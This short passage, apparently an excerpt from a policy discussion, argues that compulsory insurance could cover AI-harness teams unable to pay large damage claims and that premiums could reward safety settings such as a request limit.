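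A team with $5,000 in the bank cannot pay a $40,000 claim in full. Compulsory insurance would solve this for losses of ordinary size, and insurers could charge careful teams less. The request limit, for example, cuts the team's expected harm from $10,000 to $1,000 a year, so an insurer that can check the harness's settings has good reason to lower the team's premium.
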